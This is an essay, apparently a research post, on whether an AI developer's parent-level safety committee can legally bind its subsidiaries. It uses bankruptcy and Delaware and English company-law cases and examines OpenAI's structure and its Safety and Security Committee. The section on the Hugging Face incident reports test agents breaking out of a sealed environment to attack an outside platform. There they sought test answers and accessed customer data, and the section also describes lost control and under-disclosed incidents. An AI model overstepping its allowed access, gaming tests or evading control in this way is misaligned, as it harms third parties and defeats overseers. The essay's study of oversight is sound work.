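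As a shareholder of the bank, the parent ranked last, but as a depositor it ranked ahead of the bank's own bondholders. Without the $3.8 billion deposit, the parent would have had roughly $3.7 billion to cover $8.2 billion of debts, or about 45%. This estimate ignores interest and legal costs, and it assumes the rest of the settlement would have stayed the same, which is doubtful. Still, it suggests that the parent's creditors would not have recovered in full without the deposit.

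So what a parent's creditors recover depends on what the parent holds in its own name, including anything the subsidiary owes it as a creditor, and on whether the parent can defend those assets against other claimants. The parent's claim to the tax refunds was its weakest, since the bank's losses had produced at least some of them. A trial might have given more to the bank's side.

Suppose Larkmoor Holdings lost Larkmoor Models the way Washington Mutual lost its bank. If Holdings had enough cash, the bondholders might not care, because it could repay them without the subsidiary. But the safety board could not use cash to restrain a model that now belonged to someone else. For that, Holdings must have kept something needed to run the model, such as the weights or the contract for the chips.

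### How fast control was lost

The parent company lost control of the bank when it was seized on 25 September 2008, but the parent's creditors were still collecting money in January 2020, more than eleven years after the bankruptcy filing.

Throughout the bad months of 2007 and 2008, the parent could still choose the bank's directors, even as its shares lost value. It lost that power on the day a buyer took over the branches, loans and depositors.

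A delay of several years harms a creditor but is often tolerable, since a court can award interest. A safety body, however, gains little from winning a case years later if the new owner released the model in the first week. Washington Mutual's parent took almost six months to sue over the seizure, and by then the bank had long been part of JPMorgan.

A duty on the subsidiary would not necessarily have survived the sale either. JPMorgan took on the bank's deposits and secured debt but left its unsecured bonds with the receiver, even though they were valid obligations of the bank itself. A safety contract signed by Larkmoor Models could also be left behind if a buyer were free to take the weights without it.

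### What was peculiar to a bank

Much of this speed came from banking law. The regulator could close the bank without a bankruptcy hearing, and the FDIC could sell it the same day. Depositors can withdraw their money at any moment, so a slow public process might have destroyed what was left of the business. The parent, by contrast, went through ordinary bankruptcy. Its representatives negotiated its settlement themselves, shareholders got an official committee and an examiner, and a judge rejected the plan twice. An AI developer has no insured deposits, so it would ordinarily go through bankruptcy as the parent did, which would give a safety body more time to be heard.

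The parent was also lucky to have a deposit at its bank, as few other holding companies would. Depositors rank ahead of a failed bank's other creditors by statute, and here a healthy bank took over the deposits. Larkmoor Holdings' loan to Larkmoor Models, by contrast, ranked at best alongside Models' other debts. Bank regulators also expect a parent to support a struggling bank, a duty that has no general equivalent in company law.

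The FDIC could even block payments by the bankrupt parent. Former employees of the group claimed money from the parent under contracts and benefit plans, and its liquidating trust agreed to settle with some of them, but the FDIC blocked the settlements. In May 2015 it barred the trust from paying any of the remaining claimants, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware (2019). The trust argued that the parent had never been a party to the contracts and so owed nothing under them. In February 2019 the court threw out the employees' claims and released the money the trust had held in reserve. Later that month the junior noteholders collected the last of what they were owed.

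## When can a parent direct a subsidiary, and when is it liable for one?

Washington Mutual's parent lost control of the bank when regulators seized it. Ordinarily, a parent chooses its subsidiary's directors, and under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are expected to run it for the parent's benefit. But liability follows separate rules, so a parent can have nearly complete power over a subsidiary even though people whom the subsidiary harms usually cannot make the parent pay.

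### A solvent subsidiary with one owner

In 1986 the pipeline company Panhandle Eastern decided to give its shareholders all the stock of its subsidiary Anadarko, an oil and gas producer. People were already trading Anadarko shares in anticipation when, the day before the handover, Anadarko's board voted on new contracts with Panhandle. Anadarko later said the contracts made it accept less than ten cents on the dollar for some of what Panhandle owed it and cover a possible liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company. Anadarko's general counsel advised the board that approving unfair contracts would breach its duty to the incoming shareholders. Panhandle's president, its chairman and an officer of two other Panhandle subsidiaries voted for the contracts, outvoting the other two directors present, and then resigned.

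The new board voted unanimously to rescind the contracts, and Anadarko sued and lost. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*, Justice Walsh (1988) held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders", and that Anadarko was still wholly owned when its previous board approved the contracts. If directors can give up a subsidiary's money to benefit its parent, they can presumably delay a product for the same reason.

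The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young, LLP, et al* (2006) extended the point to a subsidiary that later failed. Trenwick, an insurance group, grew by takeovers and collapsed in 2003. Its top American subsidiary had become a primary guarantor of $260 million of the parent's credit line and had taken over about $190 million of the parent's other debt. After both companies went bankrupt, a trust holding the subsidiary's legal claims sued both companies' directors. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine dismissed the case. He held that a parent owes no fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty and care that directors owe a company) to a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's directors can support the parent's strategy without repeating the parent's deliberations. The Delaware Supreme Court (2007) affirmed for the same reasons.

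Strine made an exception for directors who believe the parent's strategy would make the subsidiary break its legal obligations. The directors of Larkmoor Models could therefore refuse to release a model if the release would violate a safety statute. They might also resist an order to halt a release if the subsidiary had promised the model to a customer by a fixed date. The law firm Morris James reads *Trenwick* as protecting subsidiary directors who follow a parent's instructions, at least when the instructions are not blatantly improper.

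Many subsidiaries, including OpenAI OpCo, LLC, are limited liability companies (LLCs) rather than corporations. Delaware lets the owners of an LLC write most of its internal rules by agreement. They can expand, restrict or abolish the managers' fiduciary duties, but they cannot abolish the implied promise to perform the agreement in good faith. An LLC need not have a board, and its parent can manage it directly. A parent's power to direct an LLC therefore depends on the agreement, which is often private.

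### When other people own shares

Suppose Holdings sells 20% of Models to investors. It can still elect every director, but those directors now owe loyalty to all the shareholders.

In *McMullin v. Beran*, the oil company ARCO owned 80% of ARCO Chemical and negotiated its sale to Lyondell. A minority shareholder complained that ARCO Chemical's directors had left the sale to ARCO. The lower court thought they were justified because no sale could go ahead without ARCO's approval. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2000 and revived the suit. The directors could not force ARCO to sell to anyone else, but they still had to form their own view of the deal and tell the minority shareholders what they thought.

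Delaware courts are most suspicious when a parent gets something that the subsidiary's other shareholders do not. The parent may then have to prove that the deal was entirely fair. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair made its 97%-owned Venezuelan subsidiary pay very large dividends. The court upheld the dividends because the minority shareholders received their proportionate share. But Sinclair also kept the subsidiary from enforcing a contract against another Sinclair company, and the minority won on that claim.

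A safety halt would usually resemble the dividends, because all of Models' shareholders would bear the lost revenue in proportion to their shares. It would be harder to defend if Holdings owned a competing model that gained customers during the halt. Models' directors would also need a reason connected to its shareholders' interests, such as avoiding lawsuits, unless Models' charter gave them another purpose, as the clause on safety decisions does for OpenAI's business.

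### When the subsidiary is insolvent

If Models' debts exceed its assets, its creditors benefit first from any increase in its value. Courts long disagreed about what the directors of such a subsidiary owe its creditors. Salazar (2006) contrasts Strine's ruling in *Trenwick America* with a ruling from Delaware's bankruptcy court that same year. In that case, *Scott Acquisition*, the court held that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe fiduciary duties to the subsidiary and its creditors.

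In *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla*, Delaware's highest court held that creditors cannot sue directors for breaching a fiduciary duty to them, even once a company is insolvent (Holland, 2007). They can sue only on the company's behalf, and the company gets whatever they win. The case concerned Clearwire, a wireless start-up that had agreed to pay more than $24.3 million for access to radio licences held by educational broadcasters. The market for radio spectrum collapsed in 2002 and Clearwire ran out of money. One licence-holder sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main funder.

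*Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vertin* (2015) sets out the directors' remaining duties. They owe no particular duty to creditors, but they must try to make the company as valuable as possible for everyone with a stake in it, which now includes the creditors. They may keep the business running or close it, and a court will respect an honest decision either way, even if the losses grow.

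When an insolvent subsidiary pays its parent, however, the money comes from the subsidiary's creditors, whereas a payment from a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary only moves the parent's own wealth around. The creditor in *Quadrant* alleged that the company had bought back notes from its sole shareholder at 92% of face value when brokers were quoting 52%. The court let the creditor keep its right to sue even if the company had since become solvent, provided the company was insolvent when the suit began.

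If Models were insolvent and Holdings ordered it to withhold its only profitable product, Models' directors could not comply merely because Holdings wanted it. They would have to decide whether withholding the product was good for Models as a whole. They could reasonably conclude that it was, since a dangerous release might destroy the company's remaining value. In a formal bankruptcy, a court would also have a say in the decision.

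### Following an order to halt a release

Suppose Models is a solvent corporation and Holdings owns all of it. On Monday the safety board learns that a model due for release on Wednesday gives too much help to people trying to make a pathogen. It votes to stop the release.

| What happens | Whom it binds, and who must act next |
|---|---|
| The safety board votes against release | Nobody, unless Holdings' charter or bylaws give the vote legal force. Holdings' directors must adopt it. |
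| Holdings' directors resolve to stop the release | Holdings' own officers. Someone must take the decision to Models. |
| Holdings instructs Models' directors | Nobody yet. Models' directors must vote. |
| If they refuse, Holdings replaces them | The removal takes effect once Holdings delivers a signed consent as sole shareholder. The new directors must vote. |
| Models' directors order the halt | Models' executives, who must instruct the staff. |
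| Executives instruct the engineers | The engineers, as employees. One of them must cancel the launch and lock the file. |

Holdings' control is weakest between the two companies. *Quadrant* repeats the basic Delaware rule that directors, not shareholders, manage a corporation. Holdings can therefore only ask Models' board to act, though it can dismiss anyone who ignores the request. Once the board has voted, its order passes down Models' ordinary chain of command.

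If Holdings also wanted Larkmoor Compute to cut off the model's chips, it would have to go through Compute's directors separately.

A sole shareholder can usually remove directors without holding a meeting or giving a reason, though some charters make this harder, and a board can act by unanimous written consent. If the documents are ready, these formalities might take an afternoon.

Large groups often make the real decisions outside the boardroom. At Shell, approval from the relevant business line generally came before the formal corporate decision, according to a legal summary on Publicnow (2021). If Larkmoor worked this way, a group head of research might tell Models' engineers to stop within minutes of finding a problem, and the directors would approve the order later. The same person could also tell them to launch before either board had heard about the problem.

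### Making the parent pay

Someone harmed by Larkmoor's model would normally sue Models. If Models could not pay, the victim would look to Holdings.

Outsiders can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, but this rarely works. The treatise *Delaware Corporation Law and Practice* finds only a handful of reported Delaware cases whose outcome depended on it. It calls *Pauley Petroleum v. Continental Oil* more typical. In that case, the court refused to order a Delaware parent to make its wholly owned Mexican subsidiary stop pursuing a lawsuit. So even when a parent completely controls a subsidiary, outsiders may not be able to get a court to make the parent use that control.

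The other way to hold a parent liable is to show that the parent itself did something wrong. The main American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced on FindLaw). In 1965, a company then called CPC set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. It sold the subsidiary seven years later. After a later owner went bankrupt, state officials examined the site and found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. Federal law makes anyone who "operated" a polluting facility pay to clean it up, and the government expected the cleanup to cost well into the tens of millions of dollars.

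The trial judge found CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC people. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Running the subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable, because the law applies to whoever runs the plant. Courts presume that people who hold posts at both companies act for the subsidiary when they do its work. The presumption weakens if they do something plainly bad for the subsidiary and good for the parent.

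But CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, held no post at the subsidiary, so whatever he did at the plant, he did for CPC. The trial judge found that he had issued directives on how the subsidiary should respond to regulators. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role. It added that a parent can monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming directly liable.

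*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it does not directly govern AI, but its reasoning draws on general company law and suggests where ordinary supervision might end at Larkmoor. A safety board that writes a policy and reads test results looks like an ordinary supervisor, while a Holdings employee who personally tells Models' engineers which safeguards to install looks more like Williams.

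### Group policies in English law

English courts give more weight to group policies. In July 2015, people in Zambia sued a local mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, over alleged toxic emissions from a mine the local company ran (Hughes-Jennett and Hood, 2019). In *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let the case go ahead in England.

Whether a parent owes a duty of care to people affected by a subsidiary's work depends on how far the parent actually involved itself in managing the relevant activity. Being the parent is not enough, as White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK-domiciled parent company may owe duty of care* stresses. Addleshaw Goddard's *Putting jurisdiction in its proper place* describes several ways a parent can take on such a duty. It might issue a group policy containing an error that causes the harm, enforce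 a sound policy and train people to follow it, take over the activity itself, or tell the public that it supervises the subsidiary.

The court rejected Vedanta's argument that a parent could never take on a duty simply by issuing group-wide policies and expecting subsidiaries to comply, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. The court relied on published material in which Vedanta had described setting standards for the mine and implementing them through training, monitoring and enforcement. That material was enough to make the claim arguable before anyone had seen Vedanta's internal documents.

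Two years later the court heard a case against Shell over oil leaks in the Niger Delta, brought by about 42,500 claimants (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2021). The Court of Appeal had stopped their claim against the parent, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision (post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2021). ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* reports that the court relied on the claimants' case and two of Shell's internal control documents. The court found it arguable that the parent had taken over or shared management of the pipelines and had taken steps to make its subsidiary follow group policies. McCorquodale's main conclusion in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021) is that a parent's involvement in management can decide the matter, whereas its control does not.

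Neither ruling found a parent liable. Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care for Environmental and Human Rights Impacts* (2019) points out that *Vedanta* decided only whether an English court could hear the case. *Okpabi* likewise decided only that there was a real issue to try. Reaching a full trial still helps claimants, because the parent must then disclose documents and may prefer to settle.

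Larkmoor Holdings has publicly promised that no model will be released until its safety board approves. Under *Bestfoods*, this is probably a general policy that would not make Holdings liable. In England, if its subsidiary Models ignored the board and the model injured someone, the victim could cite the promise as evidence that Holdings had taken responsibility for releases. That might be the first time the policy had legal force, and it would come after the release.

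### The directors' duty to keep watch

Holdings' directors also owe Holdings a duty of oversight. Under *In re Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious legal violations, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

Plaintiffs used to lose nearly all of these cases at the start. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they can get further when the board has neglected the company's central legal risk. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the complaint suggested that these never reached the directors. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

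Dangerous model behaviour would be a natural equivalent at an AI developer, at least where a statute regulates it. Holdings' directors could not excuse themselves just because Models owned the model. Delaware courts have let shareholders sue a parent's directors for approving transactions that subsidiaries then carried out.

However, the duty gives the public only limited protection. Directors must make a genuine attempt at oversight, but they need not do it well. Shareholders enforce the duty on the company's behalf, usually after something has gone wrong, and any damages go to the company. *Caremark* would be of little help to a safety board whose advice the directors heard and rejected.

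### Does control defeat the comparison with creditors?

The law on directing subsidiaries supports a serious objection to comparing a safety board with a parent's creditors. Holdings' bondholders cannot move ahead of Models' creditors, such as its caterer, but Holdings' directors can replace Models' whole board the same day if they are determined to stop a release. On this view, any safety problem lies in whether Holdings' directors listen to the safety board, and the boundary between the companies hardly matters.

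This is mostly correct for a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary. A safety board whose decisions bind Holdings is in a much stronger position than Holdings' bondholders.

But Holdings can stop only what it knows about, and Models' staff run the safety tests and choose which results to send to Holdings. Blue Bell's directors had the authority to stop production, but the warnings apparently stayed with management.

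Timing also limits what new directors can undo. Anadarko's new directors tried to cancel contracts that the old board had approved only days before, and the courts would not let them. Larkmoor's new directors could not even try to recall weights that the old board had published.

Putting the same people on both boards would help information pass between the companies, but it would weaken Holdings' check on Models. A director who approved a launch at Models would then have to vote at Holdings on whether to stop it. The idea that directors "change hats" between companies is useful for deciding which company is liable, but it is less convincing as a description of how people think, because someone who has spent a month preparing a launch is unlikely to look at it afresh in another meeting.

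An outsider can also influence a company without controlling its votes. The licence-holder in *Gheewalla* alleged that the three Goldman Sachs employees on Clearwire's board controlled the company, despite being a minority, because Goldman was its only source of money. Goldman had supplied 84% of the funds invested by March 2001. The court never had to decide whether the three had control, but a cloud provider or large investor could plausibly have similar influence over Models.

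The comparison with creditors is therefore partly misleading. The bondholders' claims rank behind other people's. The safety board of a solvent group has no one ranking ahead of it, but it depends on several people between it and the engineers to pass on accurate information and act on its decision in time. Outside shareholders or insolvency would make its position more like the bondholders', because Models' directors would then have to consider people whose interests may conflict with the board's.

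### The cost of close supervision

The liability rules can also discourage a parent from supervising, because under both *Bestfoods* and the English cases, a parent becomes more exposed as it gets more involved in the dangerous activity. Hughes-Jennett and Hood see a policy problem in making parents liable for active supervision. In *Lungowe v Vedanta sustainability policies and the duty of care*, Freshfields thinks group policies may not be enough on their own to create a duty, but expects claimants to use them to push cases towards trial.

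An invented example shows when the incentive is harmful. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and close supervision by Holdings would cut that chance to 1%. If the harm occurs, Models loses everything it has. The chance that a court would then make Holdings pay the rest is 10% if Holdings had stayed away and 50% if it had supervised. Assume that Holdings could pay, Models has no other debts and supervision itself costs nothing.

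| Value of Models | Holdings' expected loss without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 2% × (300 + 10% × 700) = $7.4 million | 1% × (300 + 50% × 700) = $6.5 million |
| $100 million | 2% × (100 + 10% × 900) = $3.8 million | 1% × (100 + 50% × 900) = $5.5 million |

Supervision halves the expected harm to the public in both cases, from $20 million to $10 million. It saves Holdings money only when Models is worth $300 million, because Holdings then has more of its own wealth at risk in the subsidiary. A parent that keeps little value in the company running its models has less reason to supervise it.

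In England, a parent's public claim to supervise its subsidiary can help to establish a duty even if the parent does not actually supervise it. A parent may therefore face the least risk of liability there if it neither supervises its subsidiary's safety work nor says anything about it. *Caremark* gives directors a reason to supervise, but they could probably satisfy it with regular reports from Models. Holdings could also move the safety board into Models, so that the people supervising releases would work for the company already liable for those releases.

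## Can OpenAI's safety committee bind the companies that run its models?

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the board of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Four companies stand between the Foundation and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which appears to run much of the business. The committee can probably stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and its chair has testified that it has delayed some releases. It is harder to know what would happen if the companies below the Foundation resisted, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee a say over the business.

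### From the Foundation to OpenAI OpCo

On 5 November 2025, eight days after the restructuring, the OpenAI companies in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman filed a statement of who owned them. *OpenAI corporate structure*, an annotated chart by Domdomegg on Wikimedia Commons, quotes the statement and fills some of the gaps from other filings.

| Company | Owners | Known role |
|---|---|---|
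| OpenAI Foundation | None (a nonprofit) | Controls the group; home of the safety committee |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The Foundation (26%), Microsoft (about 27%), employees and other investors (47%) | The for-profit parent |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | The PBC, possibly with others | Owns OAI Corporation |
| OAI Corporation | OpenAI Holdings | Part-owner of OpenAI Global |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | OAI Corporation and at least one other | Owns 99% of OpCo |
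| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | OpenAI Global | Lobbies; employs at least some senior staff |
| OpenAI, L.L.C. | OpCo | Owns foreign subsidiaries |
| OpenAI Ireland Ltd. | OpenAI, L.L.C. | Provides the service to users in the EU |

The PBC percentages come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and date from when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's share would have fallen to about 22% if OpenAI issued new stock for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

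Microsoft also seems to have a stake lower in the corporate structure. According to the court statement, it has a financial interest of at least 10% in OpenAI Global, whose parents are OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global HoldCo, Inc. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form OpCo filed with California in connection with a political committee, lists OpenAI Global's members as Microsoft and OAI Corporation and doesn't mention HoldCo. The Wikimedia chart shows no owner for HoldCo, so it's unclear whether the court statement and the form conflict.

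If Microsoft does own part of OpenAI Global directly, OpenAI Global resembles Larkmoor Models after the sale of 20% of its shares to investors. OpenAI Global's LLC agreement would then determine whether Microsoft could block an order from the PBC.

The filings are much less informative about who holds what a safety committee would want to control. The California memorandum described earlier refers to "employees of the PBC", but the lawyer who signed it listed OpCo as his company, and OpCo is also the registrant on OpenAI's *Lobbying Report*. The memorandum mentions intellectual property belonging to the nonprofit or the PBC "as the case may be", but none of these documents identifies the company that owns the model weights.

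Outsiders also can't tell which company would have to act to cut off a model's access to chips. Delaware's register includes a company called OpenAI Infra Holdings, whose name suggests data centres, but Domdomegg marks its link to the PBC as unconfirmed. OpenAI's instructions to suppliers list another company, Radix Holdings, LLC, for leases and rent. News reports said that OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank each had 40% of Stargate LLC, their data-centre venture, but didn't establish which OpenAI company held the stake.

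### The Foundation's control of the PBC

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) negotiated, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder.

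These vetoes mainly protect the Foundation's position as controller. None of them expressly covers releasing a model, publishing its weights or licensing it to someone else. The veto on selling assets applies to the assets of the PBC "and its subsidiaries, taken as a whole". Moving the weights from OpCo to a new sister company might not trigger it, because the group would own as much as before. Bayer made this kind of move when it transferred its American stake to its Canadian subsidiary.

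The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint PBC directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could remove directors they think care too much about the mission.

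Removal would have been difficult with the October 2025 shareholdings. Assuming one vote per share, shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes, and removal would have needed about nine-tenths of those. Microsoft could have blocked it alone, since the other shareholders outside the Foundation had only 47%. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. The provision weakens the Foundation's control a little, and would weaken it more if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

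The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC or to a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. That is enough time to start an investigation or perhaps go to court, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This rule applies throughout "the OpenAI enterprise", to which the Delaware Department of Justice adds "and its technology". The rule also binds the members of the safety committee, but the memorandum contains no equivalent for whoever manages OpenAI Global or OpCo.

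OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. One could reasonably call signing that contract a safety decision, a commercial decision or both, and the classification determines whether directors may take money into account.

### "PBC actions" and "controlled affiliates"

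The memorandum describes the committee's authority in two ways. The older authority comes from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The resolution lets the committee oversee and review the safety practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. An affiliate is a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. OpCo should count as a controlled affiliate of the Foundation, even several levels down the ownership chain.

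But overseeing and reviewing a decision is different from making it. A resolution of the nonprofit's board does not bind OpCo, just as the Larkmoor safety board's vote does not bind Models.

The second authority is stronger. The memorandum requires a contract between the PBC and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over "PBC actions relating to safety and security". If OpCo puts a new model on its servers and begins selling access, has the PBC acted?

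OpCo is a separate company from the PBC, which suggests that the committee's authority does not reach it. The veto on asset sales strengthens this reading, because its drafters named the PBC's subsidiaries when they wanted to include them.

The broader reading seems more likely. The memorandum requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and there was no PBC before the recapitalization, so the practice must have concerned other companies. The memorandum also treats the group's research, models and staff as the PBC's, which suggests the drafters used "PBC" loosely to mean the whole business. Under the narrower reading, the approval right might cover almost nothing, because it would apply only to what the PBC does in its own name.

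A judge would look at the contract before the memorandum's summary of it, and the contract might define the term properly. OpenAI has to give the attorney general a copy. Not For Private Gain objects that the public does not know what the contract contains or whether it is still in force.

Under either reading, the contract's known parties are the Foundation and the PBC. Unless OpCo also signed it, OpCo owes the committee no duty of its own. If the committee refused approval and OpCo went ahead anyway, the Foundation could claim that the PBC had broken its promise, and the PBC could order OpCo to stop. The order would probably work if somebody noticed in time, because the PBC's executives presumably run OpCo too.

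Another paragraph of the memorandum states more directly that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It doesn't specify which company must obey. Since the subsidiaries are not parties to the memorandum, the attorney general's clearest remedy for a breach would be against the Foundation, in the San Francisco court that both sides agreed would handle disputes. The memorandum also requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to the committee's powers. For amendments to the contract itself, the Foundation and the PBC need only send a copy promptly.

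Joint ventures are another gap in the committee's authority. If OpenAI and SoftBank each hold 40% of Stargate, it is doubtful that Stargate is anyone's controlled affiliate. The committee could tell OpenAI to stop using Stargate's chips, but it could not give orders to Stargate itself.

### Microsoft's licence and November 2023

Microsoft is not a controlled affiliate, and its licence under the April 2026 terms runs through 2032. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. That exclusion left OpenAI free not to commercialize AGI at all if the nonprofit thought that best for humanity. Not For Private Gain noted in its 2025 statement that the exclusion was gone.

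If the committee halted a model that Microsoft already had, Microsoft's licence would determine whether it also had to stop offering the model, because the Foundation's contract with the PBC could not ordinarily cancel rights that Microsoft had acquired under a separate contract. The committee could more easily stop Microsoft from offering a model it had not yet received, provided that the licence didn't oblige OpenAI to hand it over.

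Microsoft had already shown in 2023 how much influence an outside company could have over OpenAI. On 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Few people questioned its legal power to do so. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

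The directors had the votes, but the employees could leave for Microsoft, which had places for them. Microsoft also had data centres and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so they could plausibly have continued their work there. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a high price.

The employee revolt of 2023 does not show that the safety committee is powerless. Employees revolted over the dismissal of a popular chief executive with little explanation. Asking for two more weeks of tests is far less provocative, and they might welcome it. The revolt is more relevant to a long fight, such as an attempt to keep OpenAI's best model off the market for a year while competitors sold theirs. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. That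 is a commentator's judgement, but the events of 2023 give directors a reason to avoid another confrontation.

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. Many other times, he said, a model was delayed while the committee waited for information or more data it had requested before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

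This is the best public evidence that the committee has influence. It suggests that models normally go to the committee for final review before release, whichever company releases them. That fits the broader reading of "PBC actions". It also suggests that the committee can often get its way by asking questions, without needing a vote or a legal argument.

Not For Private Gain counts the testimony in OpenAI's favour but points out that the public doesn't know when the delays happened or why. They may have lasted days or months. Some may have come before the PBC existed, in which case they are not evidence about the contract. Management agreed each time, so what the committee could do about a refusal is untested.

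### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had been trying to get the answers to a test and had accessed five customer datasets.

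The incident matters here because employees had several chances to involve the committee beforehand. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team notices agents from separate tests communicating with each other, but does not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests and advise that there is no need to stop them |
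| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Nobody was proposing to release the models involved, so the power to halt a release was of little use. A committee that gets involved at a final review shortly before launch may never see a model that causes harm during testing.

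The committee's authority was probably wide enough to cover the tests. The 2024 resolution covers model development as well as deployment, and the power to require mitigation measures should include the power to pause testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to models in internal use. If the committee had learned on 27 June that agents were misbehaving, it could have asked for the tests to stop.

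It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it had any role in the decisions leading up to the attack. OpenAI did not realize for about a week that its own models were responsible, so the committee could hardly have intervened during the attack. But the important question about the earlier warnings, as with Blue Bell's listeria reports, is whether they went any further than management.

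According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Kolter is entitled to all safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but this would not have helped him if the directors did not hear about most of the incidents.

### Directors and staff

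By early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain argues that this overlap undermines the Foundation's control, because directors mainly loyal to the PBC will not use the Foundation's powers against it. It also counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

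OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors help information pass between the companies, but so can an observer such as Kolter, who can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees without a vote and gets the same papers as the directors. The Foundation could therefore have more directors who only observe the PBC's board and still be well informed.

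The regulators' conditions required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the seat. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer at the PBC. He also advises the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

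The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That seems a fair description of the whole board, but Christiano's appointment may matter more for the safety committee than one would expect from the count, since he knows the technical subject well and has no vote at the PBC to protect.

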